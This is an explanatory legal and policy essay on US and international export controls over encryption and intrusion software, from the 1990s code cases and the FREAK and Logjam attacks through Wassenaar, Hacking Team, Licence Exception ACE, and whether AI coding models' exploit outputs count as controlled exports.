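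Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that what the code can do still matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms are real and that the rule directly and materially reduces them.

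The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed that test, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the newly relaxed rules. Still, *Junger* is the only one of the three cases that produced an appeals ruling, still standing, that source code is protected speech.

All three plaintiffs wanted to publish code or share it openly. None of the courts considered a company whose software writes code privately for a paying customer. A provider could cite *Junger*, but a customer who wants a working tool and may never read the code is closer to Judge Nelson's typical user than to a professor teaching a class.

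### The 2000 rules and what remains

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect that January, allowed exports of any encryption product to individuals, companies and other non-government users. Retail products could also go to government users. Exporters generally still had to submit a product for technical review first, and exports to a few countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. Publicly available source code could be exported with almost no restrictions. Karn, an engineer, explained in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he had let his lawsuit lapse because "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

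The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (June 2002) extended the lighter treatment of mass-market software to products with keys longer than 64 bits.

The current control list keeps the 56-bit line as a lower threshold for control. A product that protects the secrecy of data with a shared key comes under the main encryption entry only if the key is longer than 56 bits, as nearly every modern product's is. The list then applies a primary-function test. It generally controls products whose main job is information security, computing, communications or networking, and leaves out products that use encryption only to support some other job. The water company's pump controller, for instance, would probably fall outside even if it encrypts its maintenance connection, because its main job is to run a pump.

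Most controlled products still need no individual licence, because a standing licence exception covers them. Exporters can classify many products themselves and file an annual report. More sensitive products need a government review, and exporters must also report sales of some of them twice a year. Certain products, such as high-capacity network equipment, still need a licence when the buyer is a government body in a country outside a list of mostly allied ones. BIS used this approach again in its 2021 licence exception for cybersecurity tools. Authors can now post standard encryption source code publicly without getting a licence or notifying the government.

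The primary-function test makes a product's purpose relevant again, but in a form that officials can check. It depends on how the product works and what it mainly does, not on a particular buyer's plans. It would help little with a hacking tool, whose primary function is the same for security testers and criminals.

### FREAK and Logjam

American companies in the 1990s often sold a strong version of their software at home and a weak one abroad, and web servers had to communicate with both. SSL, the protocol that then secured web connections, therefore included "export" options with 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit public keys. After 2000 nobody needed these options, but many developers and server operators left them in place.

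In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website, such as a public wireless hotspot, could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade security. The server would then answer with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected this key because it never asked for one, but a bug made several widely used browsers accept it. The attacker could work out the matching secret key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing, then read or change the traffic. Many servers reused the same 512-bit key for long periods, so one calculation could expose many connections. When the researchers announced the attack, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

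Logjam followed in May 2015. It used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys. It relied on a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a correctly written browser was vulnerable. Servers shared a few standard 512-bit numbers. After about a week of calculations on one of these numbers, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites with secure connections were vulnerable.

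These were demonstrations by researchers, not evidence of widespread theft, and an attacker had to be able to intercept the connection. The weak options existed because of the export rules, but FREAK also needed a programming error, and server operators had had 15 years to turn the old options off. The 1996 warning that export limits would leave international communications vulnerable was too narrow, because the weak options also endangered people inside the United States, whom the key-length limits were never meant to affect.

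### The maintainer's request under an encryption-style rule

If BIS now treated code that exploits security flaws as it treated encryption in 1996, its rules would cover the tests a coding model writes for the volunteer maintainer, regardless of how the maintainer intended to use them. Posting the tests on the project's website would count as an export.

BIS would struggle to find a substitute for key length. The designer of a cipher chooses the key length, and an official can verify it with one sample. But the harm that the maintainer's tests can do depends on how many people still use the unrepaired version. That number changes every day, and neither the maintainer nor BIS knows it.

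An exception for trusted buyers would not help much either, because the volunteer, unlike a bank, has no licence or regulator and may not even have an employer. The nearest equivalent to key recovery would be to require AI providers to keep records of requests for investigators to search. These records would help the police trace an attacker who had used a real account. They would also reveal unrepaired flaws, which would make them a target for other attackers, as a key-recovery agent's store of keys would have been.

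The comparison with encryption is strongest when it concerns how code spreads. Copying software costs almost nothing, foreign developers can write it too, and a US rule mainly binds people and companies that obey US law. If American providers refused the maintainer's request, an attacker could send it to an open-weight model. Supporters of controls could fairly answer, as the court did in Karn's case, that having fewer convenient sources still reduces use. That argument is stronger for unskilled attackers, who depend on the most convenient tool, than for foreign intelligence services.

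Encryption and exploits differ in whom they affect, so the comparison fails on this point. Encryption mainly protects its user, and it harms others indirectly, by hiding the user's plans from police or spies. (Ransomware is an exception, since it encrypts a victim's files to extort money.) When a government weakens encryption, it therefore weakens protection for users and the people they communicate with. An exploit acts on someone else's system. Most people are safer if everyone has strong encryption, but if everyone has a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw, everyone who runs the vulnerable software is in more danger.

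The success of the 2000 liberalisation is therefore weak evidence for releasing exploits freely, but it is better evidence for allowing the other half of the maintainer's request, the fixes. Fixes protect whoever installs them, as encryption does, and a rule that stopped models from finding and repairing flaws would leave software weak for everybody, including the people the rule was meant to protect. A rule against running an exploit on a stranger's server would not weaken software in this way, but it would depend on whether the server's owner had agreed, which was never an issue under the encryption rules.

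## The intrusion-software controls of 2013 and the US proposal of 2015

In December 2013 the US and 40 other governments agreed to control exports connected with software that breaks into other people's devices. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that spied on journalists and dissidents, but their text described how such software works, not who buys it or why. When BIS proposed putting the text into US law in 2015, security researchers objected that it also described their own tools.

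### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of states that agree to control exports of the weapons and dual-use goods on its common lists. It had 41 members at the time, including the US, Russia and most EU countries. The lists date from 1996, and members revise them each December by consensus. The Arrangement cannot issue licences or punish exporters. Each government writes the agreed entries into its own law and decides how to interpret them. The lists have no legal force of their own in the United States, as the lawyer Hall (2016) points out in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*.

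The 2013 additions followed the 2011 Arab revolutions, when archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold those governments surveillance equipment. One French company had supplied Gaddafi's Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic, and France backed a control on such systems. The UK led the work on spyware that infects individual phones and computers. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), the main target was products like FinFisher, which was allegedly used on 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human-rights lawyers, activists and politicians.

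The argument was almost entirely about spyware, and the control on monitoring systems caused little trouble. That control covered only products that performed every function on a list, and BIS estimated that five or six systems in the world did so.

### What counted as intrusion software

The agreed definition of "intrusion software" set two conditions. The software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". It also had to either extract or alter data on a device, or change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the program would run instructions from outside.

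Protective countermeasures are techniques that make a running program harder to hijack. Sandboxing, for example, restricts which parts of the computer a program can access, and address space layout randomisation puts parts of a program at random locations in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where they are. The definition of intrusion software left out debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track their devices.

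FinFisher fits this definition, but so do many proofs of concept. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who commented on the US proposal, explains that researchers usually prove a serious flaw in a Windows program by making it open the Calculator. This is harmless, but the program's developers never meant it to do that and the instructions come from outside, so a demonstration that also gets past address randomisation meets both conditions. The definition does not depend on who owns the computer or whether the owner agreed.

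### Controlling the tools around the software

The drafters controlled systems and software specially designed or modified for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it. They also controlled the technology for developing it, which in export law means technical information such as designs and instructions. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled because they knew that researchers exchange malicious software all the time. With a product like FinFisher, the controls cover the equipment that police officers use to build the program that runs on the victim's phone, plant it and send it commands, but not the program itself.

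British officials told Privacy International that a control on the software itself would have obstructed researchers who share malware samples. Anyone who crossed a border with intrusion software on a laptop might also have needed a licence. The Arrangement's general exemptions gave further protection by excluding most off-the-shelf software, as well as information that is public or comes from basic research. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they wanted to curb the trade in systems for deploying spyware, not the exchange of exploits among researchers.

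EU countries began to apply the controls in January 2015. British authorities read them narrowly and required no licence for reporting a flaw, for software that unlocks a phone, or for fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. Vupen, a French company that sold exploits to governments, said the same text covered every exploit. According to the blog RCE Security, one student could not publish a dissertation in full because the definitions were unclear. The exemption for public information should have covered a published dissertation, so the uncertainty seems to have deterred the student from publishing material that the rules allowed.

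### The US proposal of May 2015

BIS took longer because it was unsure how many products the text would cover. On 20 May 2015 it published a proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register. Exporters would need a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada. Almost none of the usual licence exceptions would apply, and BIS dropped the exemption for mass-market software to match its treatment of encryption.

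Officials would look favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to business partners in a group of allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They would judge other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. But they would normally refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* explains that a rootkit lets somebody place programs on a computer without detection, and a zero-day exploit targets a flaw that is still unknown. Applicants would have to say whether their product supported either one, and supply the relevant source code if BIS asked.

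BIS stated that the controls would cover products for penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems to find weak points, as well as "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS admitted it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate research. Comments were due by 20 July.

Researchers were alarmed, and BIS issued answers to frequently asked questions. Bratus quotes most of them in order to dispute them. Taken at their word, they draw these lines:

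| What an American sends abroad | Would it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| An exploit, a proof of concept or a malware sample | No |
| Unpublished information on how to find a flaw, including by fuzzing, or on what causes it | No |
| Anything presented at an open conference or sent to a software maker for publication | No |
| Unpublished information on making an exploit work reliably against protections | Yes |
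| A private toolkit that generates or delivers exploits | Yes |
| The same toolkit, sent to the company's own foreign office | Yes |

BIS confirmed that the proposal had no exceptions based on end use or end user. The buyer's identity would have affected only whether officials granted the licence. A security firm would therefore have had to apply even if everyone involved agreed that its purpose was defensive.

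### What researchers said the rule would catch

Penetration testers use exploit frameworks, programs that store many exploits and let the tester pick one, adapt it to the target and launch it. Because a framework generates and delivers intrusion software, a commercial one such as CANVAS or CORE Impact would have needed a licence, while free frameworks would probably have been exempt as published software. Frameworks accept new modules, and a researcher may announce a newly found flaw by releasing a module for it. Framework makers therefore could not promise that their products would never support a zero-day exploit, and BIS would normally have refused a licence for a product that did.

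Bratus's comment includes an example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of the company behind CORE Impact. The foreign subsidiary of an American company wants to check whether 3,000 devices are vulnerable to a newly disclosed flaw. Its headquarters has bought CANVAS, which contains an exploit for it. Under the proposal, headquarters could apply for a licence to send the tool to the subsidiary, which Arce expected to take from days to several weeks, while criminals were already using the flaw. Or it could run the test from the US, which would probably mean weakening some of the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic through. BIS expected to issue broad licences that would have shortened such delays, but had not yet written any.

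The best-known complaint about the US proposal, that it would restrict bug reports sent abroad, was overstated. The journalist Hoffman reported that an American who found a flaw in a foreign company's software would need a licence before telling the company. BIS had said that the researcher could send both the report and the exploit without a licence. The licence requirement covered accompanying information about how to develop the exploit, and only if the parties did not plan to publish it.

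The proposal could still have made software harder to repair. Bratus argues that a software maker who receives only the exploit often fixes the single case it demonstrates and misses the wider fault. To repair the fault, the maker needs the explanation of how the attack works, which BIS proposed to license. Some of these explanations stay private for good reasons. For example, the owners of a power plant may be unable to update its control system quickly, so publishing the method would put the plant at risk.

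Teams of mixed nationality faced a similar problem within the United States, because sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague counted as a deemed export. Many of the graduate students in Bratus's group were foreign nationals, and the group often worked under confidentiality agreements with companies, so the exemption for published research would not have covered that work. The rule would also have affected colleagues of different nationalities in one office and foreign attendees at the paid training courses that support many security conferences.

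Fuzzers themselves would not need a licence. But researchers were also building tools that automatically wrote a working exploit for each flaw they found, so that a software maker could see which flaws were urgent. Because these tools generated intrusion software, they would need a licence unless somebody published them.

Some of the affected products were purely defensive. Antivirus companies run captured malware in a sealed environment to study it, and Bratus argues that software specially designed for this purpose communicates with intrusion software. Cisco had recently released a tool for victims of the TeslaCrypt ransomware that attacked the ransomware, extracted the key and recovered the files. On Bratus's reading, the tool met every condition in the definition of intrusion software, so any software specially designed to deliver it would need a licence.

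### The intent inside the definition

In December 2015, Bratus raised a more basic objection in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. The drafters had hoped to describe a technical capability so that nobody had to judge intentions, but Bratus argues that the phrase "standard execution path" makes this impossible.

The phrase does not work because an inspector cannot read a program's standard path from its code. Code shows only what a program can do. What it is supposed to do depends on its developers' intentions, which they may never have written down. Nor can an inspector treat the most common behaviour as the standard, because programs must also handle rare cases correctly, and many keep old features that hardly anybody uses. Some serious flaws have come from such features. One was Shellshock, announced in 2014, where the software's developers could say only in hindsight that they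 had not intended the behaviour. Bratus adds that if computers could reliably tell normal execution from abnormal, they could also find vulnerabilities and stop attacks, and nobody would need the control.

Changing a program's execution path is also routine, and security patches do it. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts other programs' instructions so that engineers can monitor, debug or repair them. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system in this way before Microsoft offered any equivalent.

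According to Bratus, the other condition, that the software evades monitoring or defeats protections, excludes very little security research, though it might seem to exclude most ordinary engineering. Researchers and software makers care mainly about attacks that can get past existing protections, because those protections already stop the rest.

Bratus concludes that intrusion software is whatever makes a program do something its programmers did not intend. The rule therefore still depended on intent, but on that of whoever wrote the vulnerable program, who is neither the seller nor the buyer of the spyware. This reading of the text seems right, though it proves less about easy cases, since nobody seriously doubted that FinFisher qualified. The doubtful cases were mostly in research, so the vagueness would have burdened researchers most.

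Bratus and colleagues had suggested controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send out data that it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the system. Spyware has to do this to be useful, while most proofs of concept do not. They define permission as given through an interface that shows what the software will send and to whom, so an inspector could run a program and check whether it asks for permission. Read literally, the rule would still cover a security tester's tool that copies a client's files to prove that a thief could, because the client gave permission in a contract rather than through such an interface.

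### The case for a narrower control

Human-rights groups had campaigned for the controls, but most thought BIS had drafted its version badly. Privacy International put much of the blame on the missing mass-market exemption. The group had never wanted to control exploits, but it still wanted officials to review sales of spyware.

*Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015) offered the most detailed alternative. The computer scientist Collin Anderson filed it with five organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. They asked BIS to restore the exemption, give broad permission for penetration-testing products that went to non-government users, and delete the language on rootkits and zero-days. They also asked it to control technical information only when it went to a government or was for military or police work.

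Anderson and the five organisations explained why a technical line could not separate a legitimate bug report from a sale to a spyware company. Both contain much the same material, usually a description of the flaw and code that demonstrates it, and they differ in the contract and the buyer. They also pointed out that anyone with a proof of concept can replace its harmless ending with a harmful one and work out the technique from the code. Under BIS's compromise, a spyware company could therefore have received the exploit without a licence and learned the method from it, while an honest software maker might not have received the explanation it needed.

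They proposed that licensing officers look at evidence about the sale. Spyware companies advertise to police and intelligence agencies, exhibit at specialised trade fairs, and train and support their customers for years. Sellers could watch for warning signs in trainees' backgrounds or in update requests from unexpected countries. This approach would still need care, because many of the national teams that coordinate software repairs are government bodies, and a rule against sending exploits to governments could block the reports that get flaws fixed.

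### Hacking Team and its Italian licence

On 5 July 2015, two weeks before the comment period closed, hackers released about 400 gigabytes of internal files from Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan. Its product, Remote Control System, infected phones and computers, copied files and recorded conversations. The Intercept (2015) found in the files that the company had sold the software to agencies in Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and other countries. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had already traced the spyware to several of these governments, and the leak confirmed its findings.

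Some of the sales took place before any control on intrusion software existed, including one to Sudan's intelligence service, which paid 960,000 euros in 2012. When UN investigators monitoring sanctions on Sudan asked about the sale, a lawyer advising the company argued that it "should be treated like a sandwich vendor". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Policy Implications of Hacking the Hacking Team* concluded that future sanctions should name surveillance software explicitly.

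In the autumn of 2014, before the new rules applied, Italy's economic development ministry froze all of Hacking Team's exports under a catch-all provision, citing possible uses for "internal repression and violations of human rights". The company's chief executive warned colleagues that it had about two million in funds, spent about 500,000 a month and might not survive. That November the company cut off service to Sudan, which its chief operating officer described as the most sensitive country in the talks with the ministry. The freeze clearly put the company under pressure, but it may not have been the only reason for the cutoff, since the UN inquiry was also under way.

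Hacking Team then asked its government contacts for help, including the Italian military police, a customer. The ministry withdrew the freeze and, after some months of case-by-case approvals, gave the company a global licence on 3 April 2015. According to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked*, the licence covered 46 countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Bahrain and Kazakhstan. By then the new European rules were in force and undisputedly covered the product, but they restricted the company less than the older catch-all had.

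The licence did not visibly change for almost nine months after the leak. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* says that the group wrote to the ministry after the leak and never received a reply. In a statement that July, Hacking Team (2015) defended itself by stressing that Italy reviewed all its sales under the Wassenaar rules.

At the end of March 2016 the ministry revoked the global licence. It told Motherboard (*Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware*) that the political situation had changed in one of the countries the company had supplied. Observers guessed that the ministry meant Egypt, where the Italian student Giulio Regeni had been tortured and killed earlier that year. Hacking Team could still sell within the EU without a licence, and it could apply for permission to sell elsewhere, which its spokesman expected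 it to get.

Licensing let Italian officials see where the spyware went and gave them the power to stop a sale, but it did not make them willing to use that power. It also gave them little information about what customers did afterwards. The seller had trouble finding out too. In a letter to Human Rights Watch, Hacking Team (2015) explained that customers ran the software themselves, and that the company could not see their targets, the information they gathered or their reasons. Its contracts required customers only to promise that their use would be lawful and not military.

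That promise had little effect in Ethiopia. After Citizen Lab reported in March 2015 that somebody had sent the spyware to the managing director of an Ethiopian exile television station, Hacking Team asked the Ethiopian agency for an explanation. The agency replied that the man led a group that Ethiopia had declared a terrorist organisation, and Hacking Team's chief operating officer concluded that the agency seemed to be complying with Ethiopian law. Executives were angrier that the agency's clumsiness had exposed the product than about its choice of target, and in May they offered it a new contract with more training. By August the company was saying that the relationship had ended.

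### A poor substitute for purpose

An exporter's stated purpose, harmless or harmful, did not affect whether the 2013 control applied, so it was not a use-based rule in the way the EU AI Act is. Its drafters wanted to prevent a particular use, repression, but Privacy International notes that an export list needs a clear and objective specification of each item. They therefore described a technique that spyware uses, hoping this would pick out spyware. The trouble in 2015 came mainly from defining the control by technique instead of use, and from BIS's decision to drop the exemption that would have limited the damage.

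Functional definitions may still work. The control on internet monitoring systems was also functional, and hardly anyone objected, because only a surveillance system performs all the listed functions at once. A single ordinary technique, however, could meet the definition of intrusion software. In the 1990s officials could at least check key length, but they had nothing to measure in a "standard execution path".

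A rule based on the buyer, as Anderson and the five organisations proposed, would have sorted products better. A company like Hacking Team knows which government is paying it, and it cannot hide its police customers from an inspector for long if it has to advertise to them and train them. Such a rule suits a trade with a few dozen large customers. But Italy knew the product, the buyers and many of the allegations, and still licensed sales to 46 countries. A rule explicitly based on use would have depended on the same officials, and also on facts about surveillance targets that neither they nor the seller could see.

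### The US asks to renegotiate

BIS received more than 260 comments, and Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, told Congress in January 2016 that virtually all of them were negative. Some commenters thought nobody could apply the Wassenaar text without seriously harming security. Others supported its aims and suggested exceptions and clearer definitions. More than a hundred members of Congress had asked the White House to intervene. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, came to believe that the plain language of the Wassenaar text would cover important security products however it was read, and that a better American rule would therefore not be enough.

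On 1 March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote to companies and trade associations that the US had proposed deleting the control on technology for developing intrusion software, which had threatened to restrict what researchers could explain to one another and to software makers. Hall notes that Pritzker also promised to keep looking for ways to stop the spread of intrusion tools, and warned that all 41 members would have to agree to any change. The members agreed on narrower wording in 2017, and BIS brought the controls into US law in 2021.

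## The rewritten intrusion-software rules and a coding model

The first US attempt to narrow the Wassenaar text failed in December 2016, when the US delegation, which included security experts, could not persuade the other 40 members (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). A year later the members agreed on new wording, and BIS eventually added a licence exception that depends on the buyer and the buyer's purpose as well as the product. The new rules fix most of what researchers disliked in 2015, but they are suited to firms that sell hacking tools to known customers and fit a general coding model badly.

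### What changed in 2017

The members rewrote the entries for tools and know-how related to intrusion software but kept the definition of the software itself, including the phrase "standard execution path".

The 2013 entries also covered software that communicates with intrusion software, and Bratus thought this would catch antivirus companies' malware laboratories. The new entries cover software for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. A laboratory that only watches malware does not command it, so most such laboratories should now fall outside the entries. The members also excluded software that only installs updates, provided the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them and they do not turn the updated program into a hacking tool.

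Researchers gained most from two exclusions in the control on technology. "Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people handling it. Governments kept the right to check that anyone relying on these exclusions qualifies.

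Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that the industry could "breathe easier". But the antivirus company Symantec told CyberScoop that the basic problem was still the "vast over-breadth" of the definition. Symantec had a point, because the exclusions apply only to technology. Tools that generate or deliver exploits stayed on the list, including many of the frameworks that penetration testers use.

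### Licence Exception ACE

BIS took almost four more years to put the new text into US law. It published the rule, *Information Security Controls*, in October 2021 and delayed its start to 7 March 2022 to prepare guidance. The rule places the tools and the technology on the control list as "cybersecurity items" but permits many exports through a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

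An exporter can work through the current text, eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, as a series of questions.

1. **Where is the item going?** ACE never covers countries under the strictest US controls, such as Cuba and Iran.
2. **Is the recipient a government, or someone acting for one?** If so, ACE is unavailable for any country in Country Group D. That group includes China and Russia, and also Israel and Taiwan. Narrow exceptions let exporters help police and national incident-response teams in a few of these countries, including Israel and Taiwan.
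3. **Is a private recipient in a country that raises national-security concerns or is under a US arms embargo?** In those countries, which include China and Russia, ACE covers US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civil medical institutions. Other private recipients qualify only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
4. **Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission?** If so, ACE is unavailable, whoever the recipient is.

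ACE therefore combines an item test, an end-user test and a use test. It would have solved the problem Iván Arce described in 2015, because a US company could now immediately send an exploit framework to its subsidiary in any country outside the embargoed group, unless it had reason to expect misuse.

The user test produces odder results. A utility counts as a government user if a government owns 25 per cent of its voting shares, so a security firm would need a licence to send a listed testing tool to a city-owned water company in Israel. A state-owned bank apparently would not count, because the definition leaves out banks.

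The fourth question depends on whether the owner of the target system agreed, which was not a factor in any of the rules in the earlier cases. ACE also requires less foresight than a pure use-based rule, because the exporter is responsible only for what it knew or should have noticed. Under BIS's definition of knowledge, an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. A buyer can still lie, and a careful exporter who sees no warning signs will not have broken the rule.

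Exporters also have to check who their contacts work for. One company complained that this would discourage cooperation with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that some exporters would have to check, but kept the requirement because foreign governments could otherwise obtain the tools through private individuals. It also declined to write guidance on "reason to know" specifically for the security industry.

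Many penetration-testing products encrypt their traffic, so they come under the older encryption controls, which have their own licence exception. A seller could have escaped the intrusion-software rules' bar on known misuse by adding encryption to a hacking tool. In the final version of May 2022, the bureau closed this gap by adding the same bar to the encryption exception.

### How well ACE has worked

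Lawyers and officials disagreed about how useful ACE would be. DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), called the exception highly fact-specific and expected it to help with only a narrow subset of exports. BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year of the newly listed items would qualify and about 50 would need a licence. These figures are little better than a guess, because BIS had no sales data for products that had never been on the list and extrapolated from the total value of US exports of telecoms, computer and IT services.

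BIS also expected 120 licence applications a year for items under existing entries, for a total of 170. It put the cost of all 170 at $2,520, or about half an hour each at $30 an hour. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered a better number. The estimate covers filling in the form, but not paying a lawyer to work out whether the company needs a licence.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how ACE has worked in practice, and exporters who rely on it file nothing with BIS. The best indirect evidence is the drop in public comments, from hundreds in 2015 to only 12 on the 2021 rule, though several of the 12 called it complicated. The drop suggests that the changes met most of the objections, though some critics may have lost interest after six years. BIS did not amend the exception between May 2022 and August 2026.

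### The European rule on repression

The EU controls the same Wassenaar items and adds a rule about purpose. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, which has applied since September 2021, covers cyber-surveillance items that the EU's control list does not include. Cyber-surveillance items are dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems.

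An exporter needs a licence for such an item if the national authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence where the exporter has grounds to suspect such a purpose.

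Article 5 can therefore cover the spyware that runs on a victim's phone, which the Wassenaar entries deliberately omit. Like the Italian catch-all that froze Hacking Team's exports, Article 5 depends on officials who are willing to act. It does not cover a general coding model, because nobody designed the model for covert surveillance. If a spyware company used the model to write its product, Article 5 could cover the product, but the duties would fall on the company.

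### Is the model itself on the list?

Suppose an American company provides the model that the volunteer maintainer asked to find and fix flaws in a library. The US list covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. The model can generate exploits, but that ability alone does not meet the "specially designed or modified" test.

The "specially designed" test requires a property "peculiarly responsible" for exploits. Such a property is hard to identify in a general coding model, which writes an exploit with much the same skills that it uses to repair the flaw. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) supports a narrow reading. It treats a commercial tool built to deliver phone-unlocking exploits as a listed item, but not a port scanner or a vulnerability scanner that finds flaws without exploiting them. These controls would therefore not cover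 the water company's network scanner either.

The word "modified" matters more for AI companies. A company might train a model further on exploit writing and sell it to penetration testers, or use a general model to build an agent that picks a flaw, writes the exploit, delivers it and controls the captured machine. Either product would probably be on the list unless the company published it, although ACE would permit many sales. A small firm's specialised tool for defenders could then face controls that don't apply to a much more capable general model, because the test depends on what the developer set out to build.

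Commerce has tried other routes to control models. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training, on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, though in August 2026 BIS's published definitions still referred to the entry. When Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 over their hacking abilities, it relied on other powers, not the intrusion-software entries. That order also raised the question of whether a customer who only sends requests to a hosted model receives an export.

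### The exploit and the explanation

The model's answers need a separate classification. The table assumes that the provider is exporting them and that the recipient is abroad.

| What the model writes | Position under the US intrusion-software entries |
|---|---|
| A list of flaws, or an explanation of what causes them | Not covered |
| A proof of concept or a working exploit | Not covered, even if unpublished |
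| A program that sends orders to intrusion software on captured machines | Covered, but ACE may permit the export |
| Unpublished instructions for developing an exploit that defeats protections | Covered, unless the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response; ACE may also permit the export |

The rules do not cover the exploit because they do not list intrusion software itself. BIS confirms that private exploits are excluded as well as published ones. If a program is both an exploit and a tool for commanding other exploits, BIS treats it as an exploit and does not list it. General export rules such as embargoes still apply, and some military exploits fall under separate weapons controls.

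The bar on known misuse is therefore much weaker than it looks, because it limits only ACE, and exporters need ACE only for listed items. An exporter who sends a bare exploit to a customer who plans to break into a hospital doesn't breach this provision, though they may well commit a crime under other laws.

The line between exploit and explanation is especially hard to draw for a coding model, which usually returns code with a commentary on how it works. To be safe, a provider could send only the code, which would hurt the maintainer more than an attacker. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure is meant to prevent this, and BIS lists software developers among those who can qualify. But BIS also says the exclusion depends on the end use and end user, and a chat provider can rarely verify either.

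The exclusion also doesn't cover everything defenders do. Under BIS's guidance, sharing controlled information for general research doesn't qualify unless the recipient is responsible for a repair. Another exemption can cover research intended for publication.

### When publication removes the control

The regulations don't cover software and technology that someone has made public without restricting further distribution. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting them on a public website is enough. The maintainer can therefore post the tests and a full explanation of the flaw on the project's site, where any foreign government can read them.

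The US does not apply this generous rule to every kind of code. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Ready-to-run exploits raise much the same worry as the firearm files, since in both cases the reader needs no skill to turn the text into something harmful. BIS could presumably write a similar exception for these exploits, but that would obstruct the public bug reports that the 2017 changes protected.

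Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer to one customer isn't "published" merely because anyone can use the model, since the provider sends the answer only to that customer. If the answer only repeats public information, the exclusion for published information should still apply. If the model combines scattered facts into instructions that existed nowhere before, the article argues, it may have created new controlled information. This could realistically happen with exploits, because a model can write instructions for exploiting a flaw it has just found.

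### Are a model's answers controlled technology?

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) suggested in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, after the June order, that some of a model's answers might be exports. The regulations control "technology", which is information needed to develop or use listed items, and those items include software for cyberattacks. An answer that contains such information is arguably technology too. Just Security makes the same argument at greater length, noting that the definition applies whether a person or a machine produced the information.

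Just Security also reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading US developers for information about weapons. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the safeguards. Working with an expert on arms export rules, they judged that every model gave information in at least one category that the rules would probably control. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and the tests concerned weapons, not exploits. The tests show that the legal question arises in practice, but they provide little evidence of how often it would arise with a coding assistant.

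Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the June letter restricted the models and never mentioned individual answers or the listed items those answers might help develop. It adds that answers nobody has requested yet are at most "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release. This is a good objection to using the theory to justify that order. It does not affect the narrower claim about an answer that a foreign customer has already received, which the essay accepts is a release.

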